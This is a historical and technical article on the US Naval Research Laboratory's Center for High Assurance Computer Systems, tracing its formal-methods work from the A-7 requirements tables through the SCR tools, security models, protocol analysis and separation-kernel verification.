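# The Naval Research Laboratory's Center for High Assurance Computer Systems and its formal methods, from the A-7 aircraft to autonomous systems

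## Navy research on requirements and security, and the founding of the centre, 1978–1994

The Center for High Assurance Computer Systems (CHACS) is a research group at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) in Washington, DC, where it forms one branch of the Information Technology Division. Its researchers develop ways to show that software does what it must where a failure would endanger lives or expose secrets. According to NRL's page *Center for High Assurance Computer Systems*, their work now ranges from cryptographic devices to trustworthy autonomous systems, which make decisions and act under uncertainty without human intervention. The methods predate the centre and grew out of two lines of work at NRL in the late 1970s and early 1980s, one on aircraft software and one on the security of military messages.

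Both lines of research faced the problem that testing only samples what a program does. A program that reads two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years. In *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, a history of US military computer security, MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) describe exhaustive testing as usually impossible in practice, and trace how this led computer scientists towards proofs about programs as well as tests. A good sample is enough for much software, but not if one bad case in a billion is unacceptable or if somebody is deliberately looking for that case. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a computer conference in 1967 that programs "must be considered to be hostile", and the inputs from a hostile program are not random.

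A *requirements specification* describes how a system must behave but leaves open how engineers build it. Suppose a ship's launcher must never fire with its hatch closed. The specification could state that the firing signal is on only while the hatch is open, leaving engineers to choose whether to enforce this with a mechanical switch or a line of code. A *formal method* uses mathematics and logic to specify or analyse a system. Here, it might express the rule as the unambiguous formula *firing → open*, which is false only when the signal is on and the hatch is closed.

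*Model checking* automatically searches all reachable states of a model for a violation of a stated property. A model of the launcher with three on-off variables (hatch, firing signal, operator's key) has at most eight states. The tool follows every possible step from the starting state, and if it reaches a state that violates the property, it prints the path that led there. *Theorem proving* means constructing a logical proof, which software checks step by step. Such a proof can cover infinitely many cases. To show that a message queue of any length stays in order of arrival, one proves it for the empty queue, then proves that adding a message at the back or removing one from the front preserves the order.

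The purpose of this work is *assurance*, meaning justified confidence that a system satisfies its requirements. A thousand successful test firings give some assurance about the launcher. Searching every state of a model of the launcher gives more, provided the model matches the equipment, which is never completely certain.

### The A-7 flight program

By the late 1970s, researchers had proposed many techniques for keeping large programs understandable, but developers were reluctant to use them. Heninger (1980), in *Specifying Software Requirements for Complex Systems*, gave two reasons: nobody had shown that the techniques worked for programs with tight limits on memory and time, and some had no fully worked-out example to copy. A group at NRL that was led by David Parnas and included Kathryn Heninger set out to supply the example. With the Naval Weapons Center, the group planned to rebuild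 the flight program of the A-7, a Navy attack aircraft, and compare the new program with the old.

The old program had about 12,000 assembler instructions and ran on a computer with 16K bytes of memory. It took data from sensors and cockpit switches, calculated the aircraft's position, guided the pilot towards a target and calculated when to release weapons. The group picked it because its computing resources were so tight. If good engineering practice did not slow this program too much, it would be hard to argue that it did so elsewhere. The program's maintainers also found it difficult to change. The new version had to behave identically and pass the same acceptance tests, after which the group would compare the two for resource use and ease of change.

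This plan required a statement of what the program was supposed to do, but none existed. The procurement specifications had been sketchy and were now out of date. No available document was entirely accurate, different people gave different answers to the same question, and the group could settle some questions only by experimenting with the system. Even with a working program and experienced maintainers available, writing down the requirements was "surprisingly difficult". The resulting 500-page document, dated November 1978, replaced several shelves of documentation. Developing and applying the techniques took about seventeen person-months.

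The document had to describe every acceptable implementation, not one in particular, because it had to be true of both the existing program and the quite different one the group meant to build. Heninger also argued more generally that the user knows about navigation and weapons and the software designer knows about algorithms, so a requirement that dictates part of the design can stop the designer from using the best algorithm. Keeping design out was harder than the group expected. They first tried to define each output as a mathematical function of the inputs, but they kept needing intermediate values that the old program happened to calculate. Tracing those values back to the inputs would have meant describing an implementation, so they wrote the requirements in terms of the aircraft's situation instead. For instance, one output must change when the aircraft crosses 70 degrees of latitude,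 but the programmer decides how the program detects the crossing.

The group also replaced prose with tables. An early version of the document described the program's functions in ordinary sentences, which made it hard to find the answer to a specific question and let gaps and contradictions go unnoticed. The table entries had to cover every case exactly once, so a missing case left a visible gap. The maintainers' own code contained the kind of inconsistency that could go unnoticed without tables. They had changed one part of it to turn a display on at twenty-two nautical miles from the target, while another part still turned it on at twenty. The discrepancy did no great harm, but it made the program needlessly complicated for both pilots and programmers.

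The least mathematical technique in the paper is a human one.

The group drew up a long list of fundamental assumptions, which they thought would stay true of the program whatever else changed. When they met with the maintenance engineers and programmers to discuss it, the engineers and programmers rejected all but four. Each rejected assumption went onto a list of likely changes. Heninger said this approach worked because reviewers recognise errors much more easily than omissions.

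By 1980 the group had written the requirements document but had not yet rebuilt the flight program. The maintainers planned to use the document to train new staff and derive tests, but had not yet done so. The group also had the advantage of being able to check any doubtful point against a working system. Heninger acknowledged that a document for a new system would often have to give a range where the A-7 document gave a number. The approach became known as Software Cost Reduction (SCR), and the Naval Research Laboratory still lists a set of SCR tools among the centre's products.

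### Security models and military messages

Carl Landwehr worked on security in NRL's Computer Science and Systems Branch. He started from a difficulty similar to the A-7 group's. Nobody could build a secure system, or show that it was secure, without first deciding what "secure" meant. In *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, Landwehr (1981) pointed out that the Defense Department had written most of its rules for paper documents kept in safes. The rules were in English and included requirements such as "an appropriate degree of security". A formal model could provide a precise definition. Designers would show that any system obeying the model satisfies the regulations, then show that their design obeys the model, and other people could check both steps.

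The regulations can be described mathematically. Information has a sensitivity (unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret) and may belong to compartments, such as one for nuclear weapons. A security level is therefore a pair (*s*, *C*) of a sensitivity and a set of compartments. One level dominates another, written (*s*₁, *C*₁) ≥ (*s*₂, *C*₂), if *s*₁ is at least as high as *s*₂ and *C*₁ contains everything in *C*₂. A person may read a document only if the person's level dominates the document's. Someone with a secret clearance and no compartments may not read a paper marked "confidential, nuclear", because they lack the nuclear compartment.

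The best-known model built on this ordering came from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula in the 1970s. It has two main rules:

- A subject (a user, or a program running for one) may read an object only if the subject's level dominates the object's. This is "no read up".
- A subject may write to an object only if the object's level dominates the subject's. This is "no write down".

The second rule, "no write down", is needed because of programs. A clearance means that the Navy trusts an officer not to copy secrets into an unclassified memo, but a program that displays documents can also copy them to a file belonging to whoever wrote it. Landwehr contrasted such a program with a pencil, which is passive. Under the rule, a program running at the secret level cannot write anything to an unclassified file, whatever its programmer intended. Designers hoped to enforce such rules in a security kernel,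 a small part of the system that checks every access, so that they would have to verify only the kernel and not everything running on top of it.

In *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, Landwehr (1981) reviewed the projects of the previous ten to fifteen years and judged the results for security kernels "mixed, at best". KSOS, one of the most serious attempts, aimed for roughly half the speed of ordinary Unix on the same machine and fell far short. Every serious attempt he knew of to break into a particular system had succeeded, though he had little information on penetration studies of the systems he surveyed. His main advice, which brought the security work close to the A-7 project, was that developers should treat security as part of what a system must do, rather than as a separate set of requirements, and use the best software engineering available.

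NRL tried this out on military messages. In 1984 Landwehr, Constance Heitmeyer and John McLean published a security model for one application, a system for writing, releasing, receiving and filing classified messages. The clearest account of why Bell and LaPadula's rules suited it badly is *Multilevel Object Security Model* (Sullivan, Lunt and Proctor, 1986), a study by the company Sytek for the Air Force that compared the two models. Most models gave each object a single level. But a top secret document may contain unclassified paragraphs, and a system that records only the document's overall level will refuse them to people who are entitled to read them. The "no write down" rule also forbids downgrading, which offices need to do. Developers got round this with "trusted processes" that were exempt from the rules, and they often verified those less rigorously than the rest of the system or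 ignored them. Bell and LaPadula also offered no way to decide who may perform a particular job, such as releasing a message.

The NRL model is based on what a user sees. Heitmeyer and Cornwell (1985) define its terms in *Specifications for Three Members of the Military Message System (MMS) Family*. A user has a clearance and a set of roles, such as downgrader, releaser or system security officer. An object is the smallest thing with a classification, such as the subject line of a message. A container, such as a message or a file of messages, has its own classification and holds objects or other containers, which are each classified too. The system must begin in a secure state, and a command can complete only if the model's constraints hold.

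The constraints are assertions that a naval officer could read and argue with. Only a suitably authorised user may downgrade information, and nobody may copy information into an object with a lower classification. The system must display an item's classification whenever it displays the item. If a container is marked "Container Clearance Required", a user must have clearance for the whole container before viewing anything in it. For example, a user with a confidential clearance may read a confidential message in a message file classified secret unless the file has this mark. The mark is useful when items reveal more together than separately. Landwehr illustrated this problem with a picture of the Statue of Liberty captioned "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon", where the picture and caption could each be unclassified but the pair top secret.

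The NRL model leaves out the "no write down" rule because its subjects are people, not programs. This is convenient for users but makes more work for whoever has to verify the system. Sullivan and colleagues noted that all the software up to the user interface has to be verified, whereas Bell and LaPadula's rules need only a small mechanism underneath. They added that there was no formal proof that the NRL model met its own axioms. The Defense Department's 1983 criteria required such a proof for the highest rating, A1, to show that if a system starts secure, every later state is secure. Sullivan and colleagues were offering a compromise model of their own, so they had some reason to dwell on the drawbacks, but their point about the amount of code is hard to dispute.

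They also wrote the requirements much as the A-7 group had. Heitmeyer and Cornwell specified three systems of growing scope. The first only displays and files incoming messages, the second can also compose and send them, and the third adds commands for the security officer. They described each command by its visible effects, so typing "display message", choosing it from a menu and pressing a function key all count as the same command. *Requirements for the Military Message System (MMS) Family* (Heitmeyer, 1986) then set out the data types and user commands for the whole family. Meanwhile, Landwehr, with H. O. Lubbes of the Naval Electronic Systems Command, reported on how to determine the security requirements of Navy systems generally, in *An Approach to Determining Computer Security Requirements for Navy Systems*.

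### The formation of the centre

McLean came to NRL in 1980 with a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate in philosophy, and worked on formal techniques for developing and analysing security models. In *NRL Computer Security Pioneer Dr. John McLean Retires*, the laboratory's notice of his retirement, Parry (2019) credits him with helping to form CHACS between 1988 and 1994. This span of years suggests that the centre took shape gradually. McLean set up and led its Formal Methods Section, and became the centre's director in 1994. He supervised about 50 scientists and support staff, who worked on communication security, computer security, network security, formal methods, software engineering, and the certification and engineering of security products.

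The centre has a research component and an engineering component. According to an older version of its Naval Research Laboratory page, the research side works from basic research up to technology demonstrations, the engineering side works from applied research up to technology close to production, and each is supposed to learn from the other's experience. This structure suited a group whose methods had come out of a real flight program and a real messaging problem. The centre also maintains liaison with the NSA.

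Landwehr stayed at NRL until 1999 and later led cybersecurity research programmes at the National Science Foundation and at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Heitmeyer, who had spent the mid-1980s specifying message systems, returned to the A-7 tables in the 1990s and began building software that could check them.

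## The SCR method and its checking tools, 1993–2005

The A-7 document relied on its readers to spot gaps and contradictions in the tables. In the early 1990s, Heitmeyer's group at CHACS began writing software to do this. Software can check a table only if it has an exact mathematical meaning, but the original document left some meanings open. For instance, an aircraft with no weapon allocated was in no weapons mode. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw supplied the missing definitions in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (1996). They modeled a system as a state machine, an idea they took partly from NRL's 1984 security model for military messages.

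### Four variables and four relations

The group built on the Four-Variable Model, which David Parnas, the leader of the A-7 work, developed with Jan Madey. Monitored quantities are things in the world that a system responds to, such as the water pressure in a reactor. Controlled quantities are things in the world that the system sets, such as the flow of coolant. Input data are the values that the software reads from sensors, and output data are the values that it writes to devices such as valves. Four relations connect them:

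- NAT describes what physical laws and the environment allow the monitored and controlled quantities to do.
- REQ describes the relation that the system must maintain between monitored and controlled quantities.
- IN describes how sensors turn monitored quantities into input data.
- OUT describes how devices turn output data into controlled quantities.

Engineers start with REQ, so they write about pressure and coolant and leave sensor readings for later. If a plant replaces its sensors, IN changes but REQ stays the same. Software is acceptable if, for any behavior of the environment that NAT allows, the sensors, software and devices together produce a result that REQ permits.

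SCR has a small vocabulary for writing REQ. A *condition* is true or false of one state of the system, and an *event* is a change between two states. The basic notation for an event is

@T(c) WHEN d = ¬c ∧ c′ ∧ d

where c is a condition before the change and c′ is the same condition after it. In words, c was false, c is now true, and d held before the change. A *mode class* is a state machine whose states, called modes, divide the system's behaviour into cases. A *term* is a named intermediate value that saves the author from repeating a long expression.

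### The safety-injection example

The main example in the 1996 paper is a simplified safety system for a nuclear reactor. It adds coolant to the core when water pressure falls too low. An operator can block the injection with one switch, Block, and cancel the block with another, Reset. The mode class Pressure has the modes TooLow, Permitted and High, and the constants Low and Permit mark the boundaries between them. Suppose that Low is 900 and Permit is 1,000. A mode transition table defines how Pressure changes:

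| Old mode | Event | New mode |
|---|---|---|
| TooLow | @T(WaterPres ≥ Low) | Permitted |
| Permitted | @T(WaterPres ≥ Permit) | High |
| Permitted | @T(WaterPres < Low) | TooLow |
| High | @T(WaterPres < Permit) | Permitted |

An event table defines the term Overridden, which is true while the operator's block is in force. "@T(Inmode)" means that the system enters the group of modes in that row from outside it, and "False" means that no event can have this result:

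| Mode | Overridden becomes true | Overridden becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| High | False | @T(Inmode) |
| TooLow, Permitted | @T(Block = On) WHEN Reset = Off | @T(Inmode) OR @T(Reset = On) |

A condition table then defines the controlled quantity:

| Mode | SafetyInjection is Off | SafetyInjection is On |
|---|---|---|
| High, Permitted | True | False |
| TooLow | Overridden | NOT Overridden |

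Here is what the tables require if the pressure starts at 950 with both switches off and then drops:

| Change | Pressure | Overridden | SafetyInjection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 950 | Permitted | false | Off |
| Pressure falls to 880 | TooLow | false | On |
| Operator turns Block on | TooLow | true | Off |
| Pressure rises to 920 | Permitted | true | Off |
| Pressure rises to 1,010 | High | false | Off |
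| Pressure falls to 980 | Permitted | false | Off |
| Pressure falls to 880 | TooLow | false | On |

In the last step, coolant flows even though the Block switch is still on. Under the table, a block starts when the operator turns the switch on and ends once the pressure has recovered to High. To block the injection again, the operator has to turn the switch off and back on. The tables specify this behavior unambiguously, though a designer may not want it.

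### Checking tables row by row

Two properties matter most for such tables. *Coverage* means that a condition table gives a result in every case. If the conditions in a row are c₁ to cₙ, then c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ must always be true. *Disjointness* means that a table never gives two results for the same case, so cᵢ ∧ cⱼ must be false for every pair of different entries in the row. Event tables need only Disjointness, because a variable keeps its old value if none of the listed events occurs.

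If someone writing the safety-injection tables forgets the NOT in the last row, both entries read "Overridden". Injection must then be both off and on when the block is in force, which violates Disjointness. When the block is not in force, the table gives no value, which violates Coverage.

The paper also includes a subtler mistake, in the second row of the table for Overridden:

| Mode | Overridden becomes true | Overridden becomes false |
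|---|---|---|
| TooLow, Permitted | @T(Block = On) WHEN Reset = Off | @T(Block = On) OR @T(Reset = On) |

The checker tests whether both entries can happen at once. The left entry cannot coincide with @T(Reset = On), since Block and Reset would have to change together and the model lets only one input change at a time. It can coincide with @T(Block = On), which leaves

Block = Off ∧ Block′ = On ∧ Reset = Off

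and this is perfectly possible. An operator who turns Block on while Reset is off makes Overridden both true and false.

The checker does all this without running the system. Searching all reachable states quickly becomes impractical, since 40 on-off variables already have about a trillion combinations. To check a row, the checker instead tests a short logical formula. In the worst case this also takes time exponential in the formula's length, but modes split the specification into many small formulas that the checker can treat separately. It can also report exactly which row is at fault and give an example of the missing or contradictory case. However, it does not establish whether the system can ever reach the situation it flags, so some warnings may concern impossible events.

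### The A-7 experiments

The group tried the checker on a 1992 revision of the A-7 requirements document. A team of NRL computer scientists, including Labaw, and a team of engineers who maintained the flight program had already reviewed it carefully.

The tool flagged 19 errors in 36 condition tables with 98 rows. Two were false alarms about combined settings of two input devices, which the group cleared by hand. The 17 real errors were all failures of Coverage. Nine came from one variable, Slewing, whose third value the authors had forgotten. Three more arose because the revised document used four steering phases instead of three, and some tables still covered only three. The group explained convincingly that a reviewer can see an overlap by looking at the table, but to see a gap one must know every value a variable can take, and that information was elsewhere in the document or missing.

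The three mode transition tables had 700 rows, in which the tool flagged 57 Disjointness errors, 54 of them in the weapons modes. A few may concern events that cannot occur in practice. In one case, if the Doppler radar came up at a latitude between 70 and 80 degrees and certain other conditions held, the system could enter either of two navigation modes. The tool compared 4,319 pairs of events, of which only 1,691 needed real logical analysis. Checking all the tables took 245 seconds on a workstation of the time.

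In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Consistency Checks for SCR-Style Requirements Specifications*, Heitmeyer and Labaw (1993) had found fewer errors with a cruder tool. The later result is striking because the A-7 group had chosen tables to make gaps visible. It is weaker evidence about safety because the researchers did not trace any of the errors to the flight program.

They cited the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada as an example of the cost of doing such checks by hand. Its shutdown systems had SCR-style requirements, and reviewers inspected documents weighing 40 kilograms. The certification cost more than $40 million, though this included comparing the requirements with the code, which the SCR checker does not do. Parnas complained that the reviewers spent too much time on simple properties like Coverage, which distracted them from harder questions about safety.

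Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed a rival to SCR, the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML), and used it to specify TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system for airliners. RSML combines diagrams with tables of conditions, and its checker found errors in the TCAS II requirements that an extensive manual review had missed. Heimdahl and Leveson (1996), in *Completeness and consistency in hierarchical state-based requirements*, describe a method that shares SCR's advantage of not searching the whole state space.

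SCR and RSML differ mainly in what counts as a step. In SCR the system finishes processing one input before it takes the next, whereas in RSML one outside event can set off a chain of smaller steps, potentially without end. Heitmeyer's group argued that this makes RSML harder to check, but conceded in 1996 that nobody had yet compared the two methods quantitatively on realistic systems. RSML's developers later found its steps hard to understand and prone to error, and both of its successor languages use steps similar to SCR's.

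### Consistent tables and wrong requirements

A specification can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. The correct safety-injection tables above satisfy Coverage and Disjointness, but they can fail if the pressure drops from 1,010 to 880 in a single step. The only event listed for High is a fall below Permit, so the mode becomes Permitted and the coolant stays off. A further fall to 850 changes nothing, because the mode changes from Permitted to TooLow only when the pressure falls from 900 or more to less than 900. The tables are safe only if the pressure can never cross the whole Permitted band in a single step. This is an assumption about NAT, and checking the tables cannot show whether it is true.

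Later versions of the toolset had a place to record such assumptions. The cruise-control example in *Tools for constructing requirements specifications* (Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues, 2005) includes two that limit how much a car's speed can change from one state to the next.

Other tools help people compare a specification with what they want. The simulator runs a sequence of inputs through the tables, shows how each variable changes and reports any violation of a stated property. The group also built a simulated cockpit for it, so that pilots could test an attack aircraft's requirements by clicking on controls, without reading the tables.

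The invariant generator instead derives facts that hold in every reachable state. For the cruise control, it derived that in Cruise mode the ignition is on, the engine is running, the brake is off and the lever is not at "off". It uses the rule that a condition holds throughout a mode if it is always true when the system enters the mode and the system always leaves the mode when the condition becomes false. If an engineer disagrees with a derived fact, they have found a mistake. Heitmeyer (1998) reports in *Using the SCR\* Toolset to Specify Software Requirements* that the tool derived more than 20 such facts from the A-7 mode tables.

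The basic model makes three further simplifications, which the group defended with varying success.

SCR assumes determinism, so each state and input lead to exactly one next state. In its 1993 report, the group acknowledged that this can force authors to specify more than they need to, because they must pick one response even when two would be acceptable. It argued that deterministic systems are much easier to specify and analyse, and that even where an author wants to leave a choice open, a warning lets them confirm that they meant to.

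The model also lets only one input change at a time. If two inputs change together, SCR treats the changes as two successive events, in either order. Suppose an operator turns on Block and Reset at the same moment while coolant is flowing. Either order ends with coolant flowing, but if Block comes first, the tables turn the coolant off for one step, so an analyst must consider both orders.

Ideal timing is the most serious simplification. The basic model assumes that the system measures everything perfectly and responds at once, which no real system does. *Applying the SCR Requirements Method to the Light Control Case Study* (Heitmeyer and Bharadwaj, 2000) describes a process in which engineers first specify the ideal behaviour, then the devices, then the software that reads and drives them, and finally what happens when hardware fails. They add timing limits and tolerances to the ideal version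 separately. SCR can also express durations, so the cruise control can require a driver to hold the lever for more than half a second before the car accelerates. Specifying in stages is a sensible way to organise the writing, but the tools lagged behind. In 2005 the toolset recorded accuracy requirements but did not use them in its automated analyses.

### Model checking a weapons control panel

Once the tables are consistent, engineers can check them against properties specific to the system. The SCR toolset does this with Gerard Holzmann's model checker Spin. A specification can have too many states to check, and it has infinitely many if any variable is a real number. Engineers therefore usually check an abstraction, a smaller model that leaves out detail. An abstraction is *sound* if every property that holds in it also holds in the original. If it is also *complete*, every violation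 in it corresponds to a violation in the original.

In *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications*, Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues (1998) applied these techniques to a control panel that operators of a US military system use to set up weapon launches. A contractor with no knowledge of SCR had written the requirements, which had 258 variables and six safety properties. The group scanned the document and turned it into SCR tables, which had 233 variables after the group made corrections and removed duplicates.

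One safety property requires that a vent valve on the launcher open only when the pressure difference between weapon and launcher is safe. Formally, at least one of two pressure sensors must read between 7.7 and 15.3 when the valve opens. Only 55 variables could affect this property, so the group removed the rest. Five of these were real numbers, and the group replaced each with a handful of ranges. For one sensor, the specification and the property together used only six thresholds to distinguish readings, so seven ranges could replace infinitely many values.

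Spin found a violation in less than 30 seconds. After a sequence of five inputs, the valve opens although both sensors read outside the safe range. This could have been a false alarm, because one variable depended on the difference between the two readings, which the ranges did not record, and the group had let that variable be true or false at random. Doing so kept the abstraction sound but did not guarantee that it was complete. The group therefore picked actual pressures within Spin's ranges and ran the sequence on the full specification in the simulator, which reported the same violation. Safety engineers who knew the panel confirmed it.

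Some of the violations Spin found would require three sensors to fail at once. Others were more plausible, involving a single faulty valve sensor while the pressure really was unsafe.

Heitmeyer reports in *SCR* that the work took slightly more than one person-week, or about a person-month with a working prototype. The contractor's document was unusually precise, and most of its definitions were already formulas that translated easily into tables, so the work took less time than it would have with a typical prose specification.

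Model checking remained better at finding violations than at ruling them out. Two of the cruise control's ten stated properties were false. Spin found violations of both and verified seven of the eight true properties, most of them only with an abstraction that the 2005 team had built by hand. It verified the eighth only in part. Salsa, a newer tool in the set that reasons about formulas directly, proved all eight without a hand-made abstraction, as did the theorem-proving tool TAME. In a paper submitted in 2016, Aguirre and Frias still considered SCR specifications difficult to model check, because their variables often have very large ranges and the environment can behave in so many ways.

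### Use in industry

In 1993 and 1994, engineers at Lockheed used CoRE, a version of SCR, to specify the flight program of the C-130J transport aircraft. This was the largest early application of SCR, and the engineers had little help from tools. The specification had more than 1,000 tables, for a program of at least 230,000 lines. The project is good evidence that the notation works on a large system, but it doesn't show that the checking tools do.

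Other organisations also tried the tools. NASA researchers used the consistency checker on software requirements for the International Space Station and found ambiguities and missing assumptions. A team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory analysed two components of the Deep Space-1 spacecraft that were meant to limit the damage from a single fault. Engineers at the avionics company Rockwell found 28 errors in a flight guidance system's requirements, which the project leader had considered "our best effort at producing a correct specification manually". They found about a third while entering the specification, a third with the consistency checker and a third in the simulator. That the engineers found errors while entering the specification suggests that writing requirements precisely is useful even before any software checks them.

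Three Lockheed Martin sites used the tools from 1999 until at least 2005 for flight control, fire control and other avionics. By 2005, more than 200 organisations were "experimenting" with them, but that term is too vague to show how much they used them. Most of these accounts come from the group that built the tools, and the number of errors found does not show how many remained.

The tools also depend on someone writing a good specification. In *Tools for Formal Specification, Verification, and Validation of Requirements* (1997), Heitmeyer, Kirby and Labaw hoped that familiar-looking tables would overcome developers' reluctance to use formal methods. The tables did spare developers the formal logic, but after teaching courses on SCR, Heitmeyer and colleagues reported in 2005 that practitioners still found it very hard to write a precise, unambiguous specification. They listed help with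 this as a long-term goal.

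## Proving security properties of protocols and devices, 1990s–2008

The SCR tools check for accidental errors. CHACS also worked on systems that attackers try to defeat, including network protocols and encryption devices.

### Protocols and networks

Catherine Meadows built the NRL Protocol Analyzer to check cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which two computers agree on a key or prove who they are. It models an attacker who can read, block, alter and forge any message on the network. The user describes an insecure state, such as one where the attacker knows a key that two honest parties think is secret. The Analyzer then works backwards, finding every step that could have led to that state, then every step that could have led to those. A path that reaches the starting state is an attack, and if every path instead runs into a state that can never occur, the attack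 is impossible in the model. Because an attacker can open any number of sessions and build ever longer messages, there are infinitely many states, so the user has to prove lemmas that rule out whole families of them at once.

In 1996 Meadows reported on the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, which dates from 1978. Alice sends Bob a random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read it. Bob returns it with a random number of his own, encrypted for Alice. Alice then sends Bob's number back, encrypted for Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice because only she could have read his reply. Suppose the insecure state is one where Bob believes this but an attacker, Mallory, knows Bob's number. A backward search from that state shows that Mallory could have learned the number if Alice encrypted it for him. Alice would do that if she had opened a session with Mallory and thought the number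 was his. So Mallory re-encrypts Alice's opening message for Bob and passes Bob's reply to Alice still encrypted. Gavin Lowe had published this attack in 1995, and the Analyzer found it too. Bob can prevent it by putting his name in his reply.

Meadows developed the Analyzer's successor, Maude-NPA, with Santiago Escobar and José Meseguer. It keeps the backward search but handles more of the algebraic properties of encryption, such as operations that cancel each other out.

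The Network Pump, another NRL design of the 1990s, addresses a practical problem with the "no write down" rule. An unclassified computer may send data up to a secret one, but reliable communication needs acknowledgements, and those travel down. A malicious program on the secret side could leak secret data through their timing by acknowledging quickly for a 1 and slowly for a 0. The Pump sits between the two computers, stores each message in a buffer and sends the acknowledgement itself after a random delay. The average delay follows the recent speed of the secret side, so that the sender does not overfill the buffer, but any single delay reveals little. Some information can still leak through the average.

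Also in the 1990s, David Goldschlag, Michael Reed and Paul Syverson of NRL invented onion routing, which wraps a message in layers of encryption so that each relay learns only the previous and next stops. Onion routing later became the basis of the Tor network.

### Cryptographic devices for the Navy

Heitmeyer's group began proving security properties through its work on a family of Navy encryption devices, the Programmable Embeddable Infosec Product (PEIP). *Verifying a Separation Kernel for a Cryptographic Device* (Heitmeyer, 2002) describes work on two of them. PEIP I served a radio receiver, and by 2002 the NSA had certified it and the Navy had installed it aboard submarines. The group translated the device's prose requirements into SCR tables and ran the consistency checker, the simulator and Spin on them. It then used theorem proving to check seven security properties, including that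 the device must erase its keys if somebody tampers with it.

The group used PVS, a general-purpose theorem prover from SRI International. PVS checks every step of a proof, but its commands do not match the way people reason. Telling it to use induction takes several lines of nested code. The GRIND command tries to finish a proof automatically. In a table matching PVS commands to steps in hand proofs, Heitmeyer described it as "A miracle happens here -- maybe". The group therefore built TAME (Timed Automata Modeling Environment), a layer on top of PVS for proving properties of state machines. Its commands correspond to steps such as "suppose", "apply the precondition" and "it is now obvious".

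Many of these proofs use induction, showing that the property holds at the start and that no event can break it. Induction can fail even for a true property, because the proof must also cover states that the machine never reaches. One PEIP I property required the device to be in initialisation, standby, alarm or off mode whenever its backup power voltage was too high. The invariant generator used the tables to derive that this voltage is never too high in the configuration, idle and traffic-processing modes. Such facts can serve as lemmas to rule out the unreachable states. TAME proved each true property in a few seconds to a few minutes, and the analysis showed that the specification violated one property.

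PEIP II was a harder case because it both receives and transmits, and it handles data at many security levels. Each channel has its own memory, while algorithms and keys are stored in shared memory until an operator configures a channel with them. Under the security policy, data must never flow from one channel to another.

A *separation kernel* is a small operating system core that keeps the data of different partitions of one device apart. John Rushby proposed the idea in 1981. In his words, "it must appear as if each regime is a separate, isolated machine", where a regime is what later authors call a partition. The kernel in PEIP II decides which process may read or write which area of memory, starts processes when interrupts arrive, and wipes storage when it switches from one task to the next. Heitmeyer used three bad processes to show what its access table must exclude:

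| Process | Temporary buffer | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | read | write |
| Second | write | read | – |
| Third | read | – | write |

The first process copies data directly from one channel to another. The second and third each use only one channel, but together they leak just as much as the first, so checking separately that each process stays within a single channel is not enough to approve it.

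The NSA wanted an "EAL7-like" evaluation of this kernel. EAL7 is the highest of seven assurance levels in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The group first proposed to work top-down by specifying an ideal separate machine for each channel, proving that the combination keeps data apart, and proving that a single machine with a separation kernel correctly refines that combination. Tests generated from the specification would then check the real kernel against it. The NSA proposed the shorter approach of specifying the kernel itself, proving that this specification enforces separation, and walking through the code to confirm that the code matches it.

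The NSA's proposal won, and it was probably the better one, partly because it was shorter. Heitmeyer found the early top-down work critical for understanding the kernel, but that work had ignored temporary storage and the need to wipe memory between processes, which is where the indirect leak in the table occurs.

### Defining separation

Heitmeyer, Archer, Elizabeth Leonard and John McLean, by then the centre's director, described the full method in two papers, *Formal specification and verification of data separation in a separation kernel* (2006) and *Applying Formal Methods to a Certifiably Secure Software System* (2008). The literature calls the device ED, for "embedded device". It is very likely PEIP II, given the overlap in team, task and type of evaluation.

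The kernel had only 3,000 lines of C and assembly code, according to Zhao's *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015), but the NRL team considered it much too costly to verify all of a program's code. It chose instead to build a compact model with only the information needed to reason about security, prove the property for that model, and then show that the code behaves as the model does.

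The model, or *top-level specification*, was 15 pages of precise prose. In 2002 the group had planned to write it in the style of the 1984 military message model, so that the device's designers, its customers and the NSA could all read it. The model is a state machine whose state records which partition is processing data, what each memory area contains, and whether the kernel has wiped that area. Events are either internal, where the kernel starts a process, or external, where a host computer writes to a partition's input buffer or reads from its output buffer.

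The team broke data separation down into five properties:

- *No-Exfiltration*: an event in one partition can change only that partition's memory.
- *No-Infiltration*: what happens to a partition's memory does not depend on data outside it.
- *Temporal Separation*: whenever no partition is processing data, every partition's data areas are clear.
- *Separation of Control*: only one partition processes data at a time. If a partition is inactive both before and after an event, its memory stays the same.
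- *Kernel Integrity*: shared memory does not change while a partition processes data.

No-Exfiltration is the simplest to write as a formula. Let *s* be a state, *e* an event in partition *j*, and *s′* the state that follows. If *a* is any memory area and *A*ⱼ is the set of areas that belong to *j*, then

*a*(*s*) ≠ *a*(*s′*) ⇒ *a* ∈ *A*ⱼ

So if the event changed an area, the area belongs to *j*. No-Infiltration needs two states, *s*₁ and *s*₂, which agree on all of partition *i*'s memory but may differ everywhere else. Apply the same event to both, and the results must still agree on *i*'s memory:

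(∀*a* ∈ *A*ᵢ) *a*(*s*₁) = *a*(*s*₂) ⇒ (∀*a* ∈ *A*ᵢ) *a*(*s*₁′) = *a*(*s*₂′)

Neither No-Exfiltration nor No-Infiltration implies the other. If a process on channel 1 copies a message from channel 2's memory into channel 1's, it satisfies No-Exfiltration because it changes only channel 1's memory. It violates No-Infiltration because channel 1's new contents depend on what channel 2 held. If the process instead wipes channel 2's memory, it satisfies No-Infiltration, since channel 2 ends up blank whatever the other channels held, but violates No-Exfiltration because an event on channel 1 has changed channel 2's memory.

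The other properties deal with leaks over time and through shared storage. A process violates Kernel Integrity if it leaves channel 1's data in shared memory for a later process to collect. Temporal Separation requires that nothing from a partition's previous job remain when an operator configures the partition for a new one.

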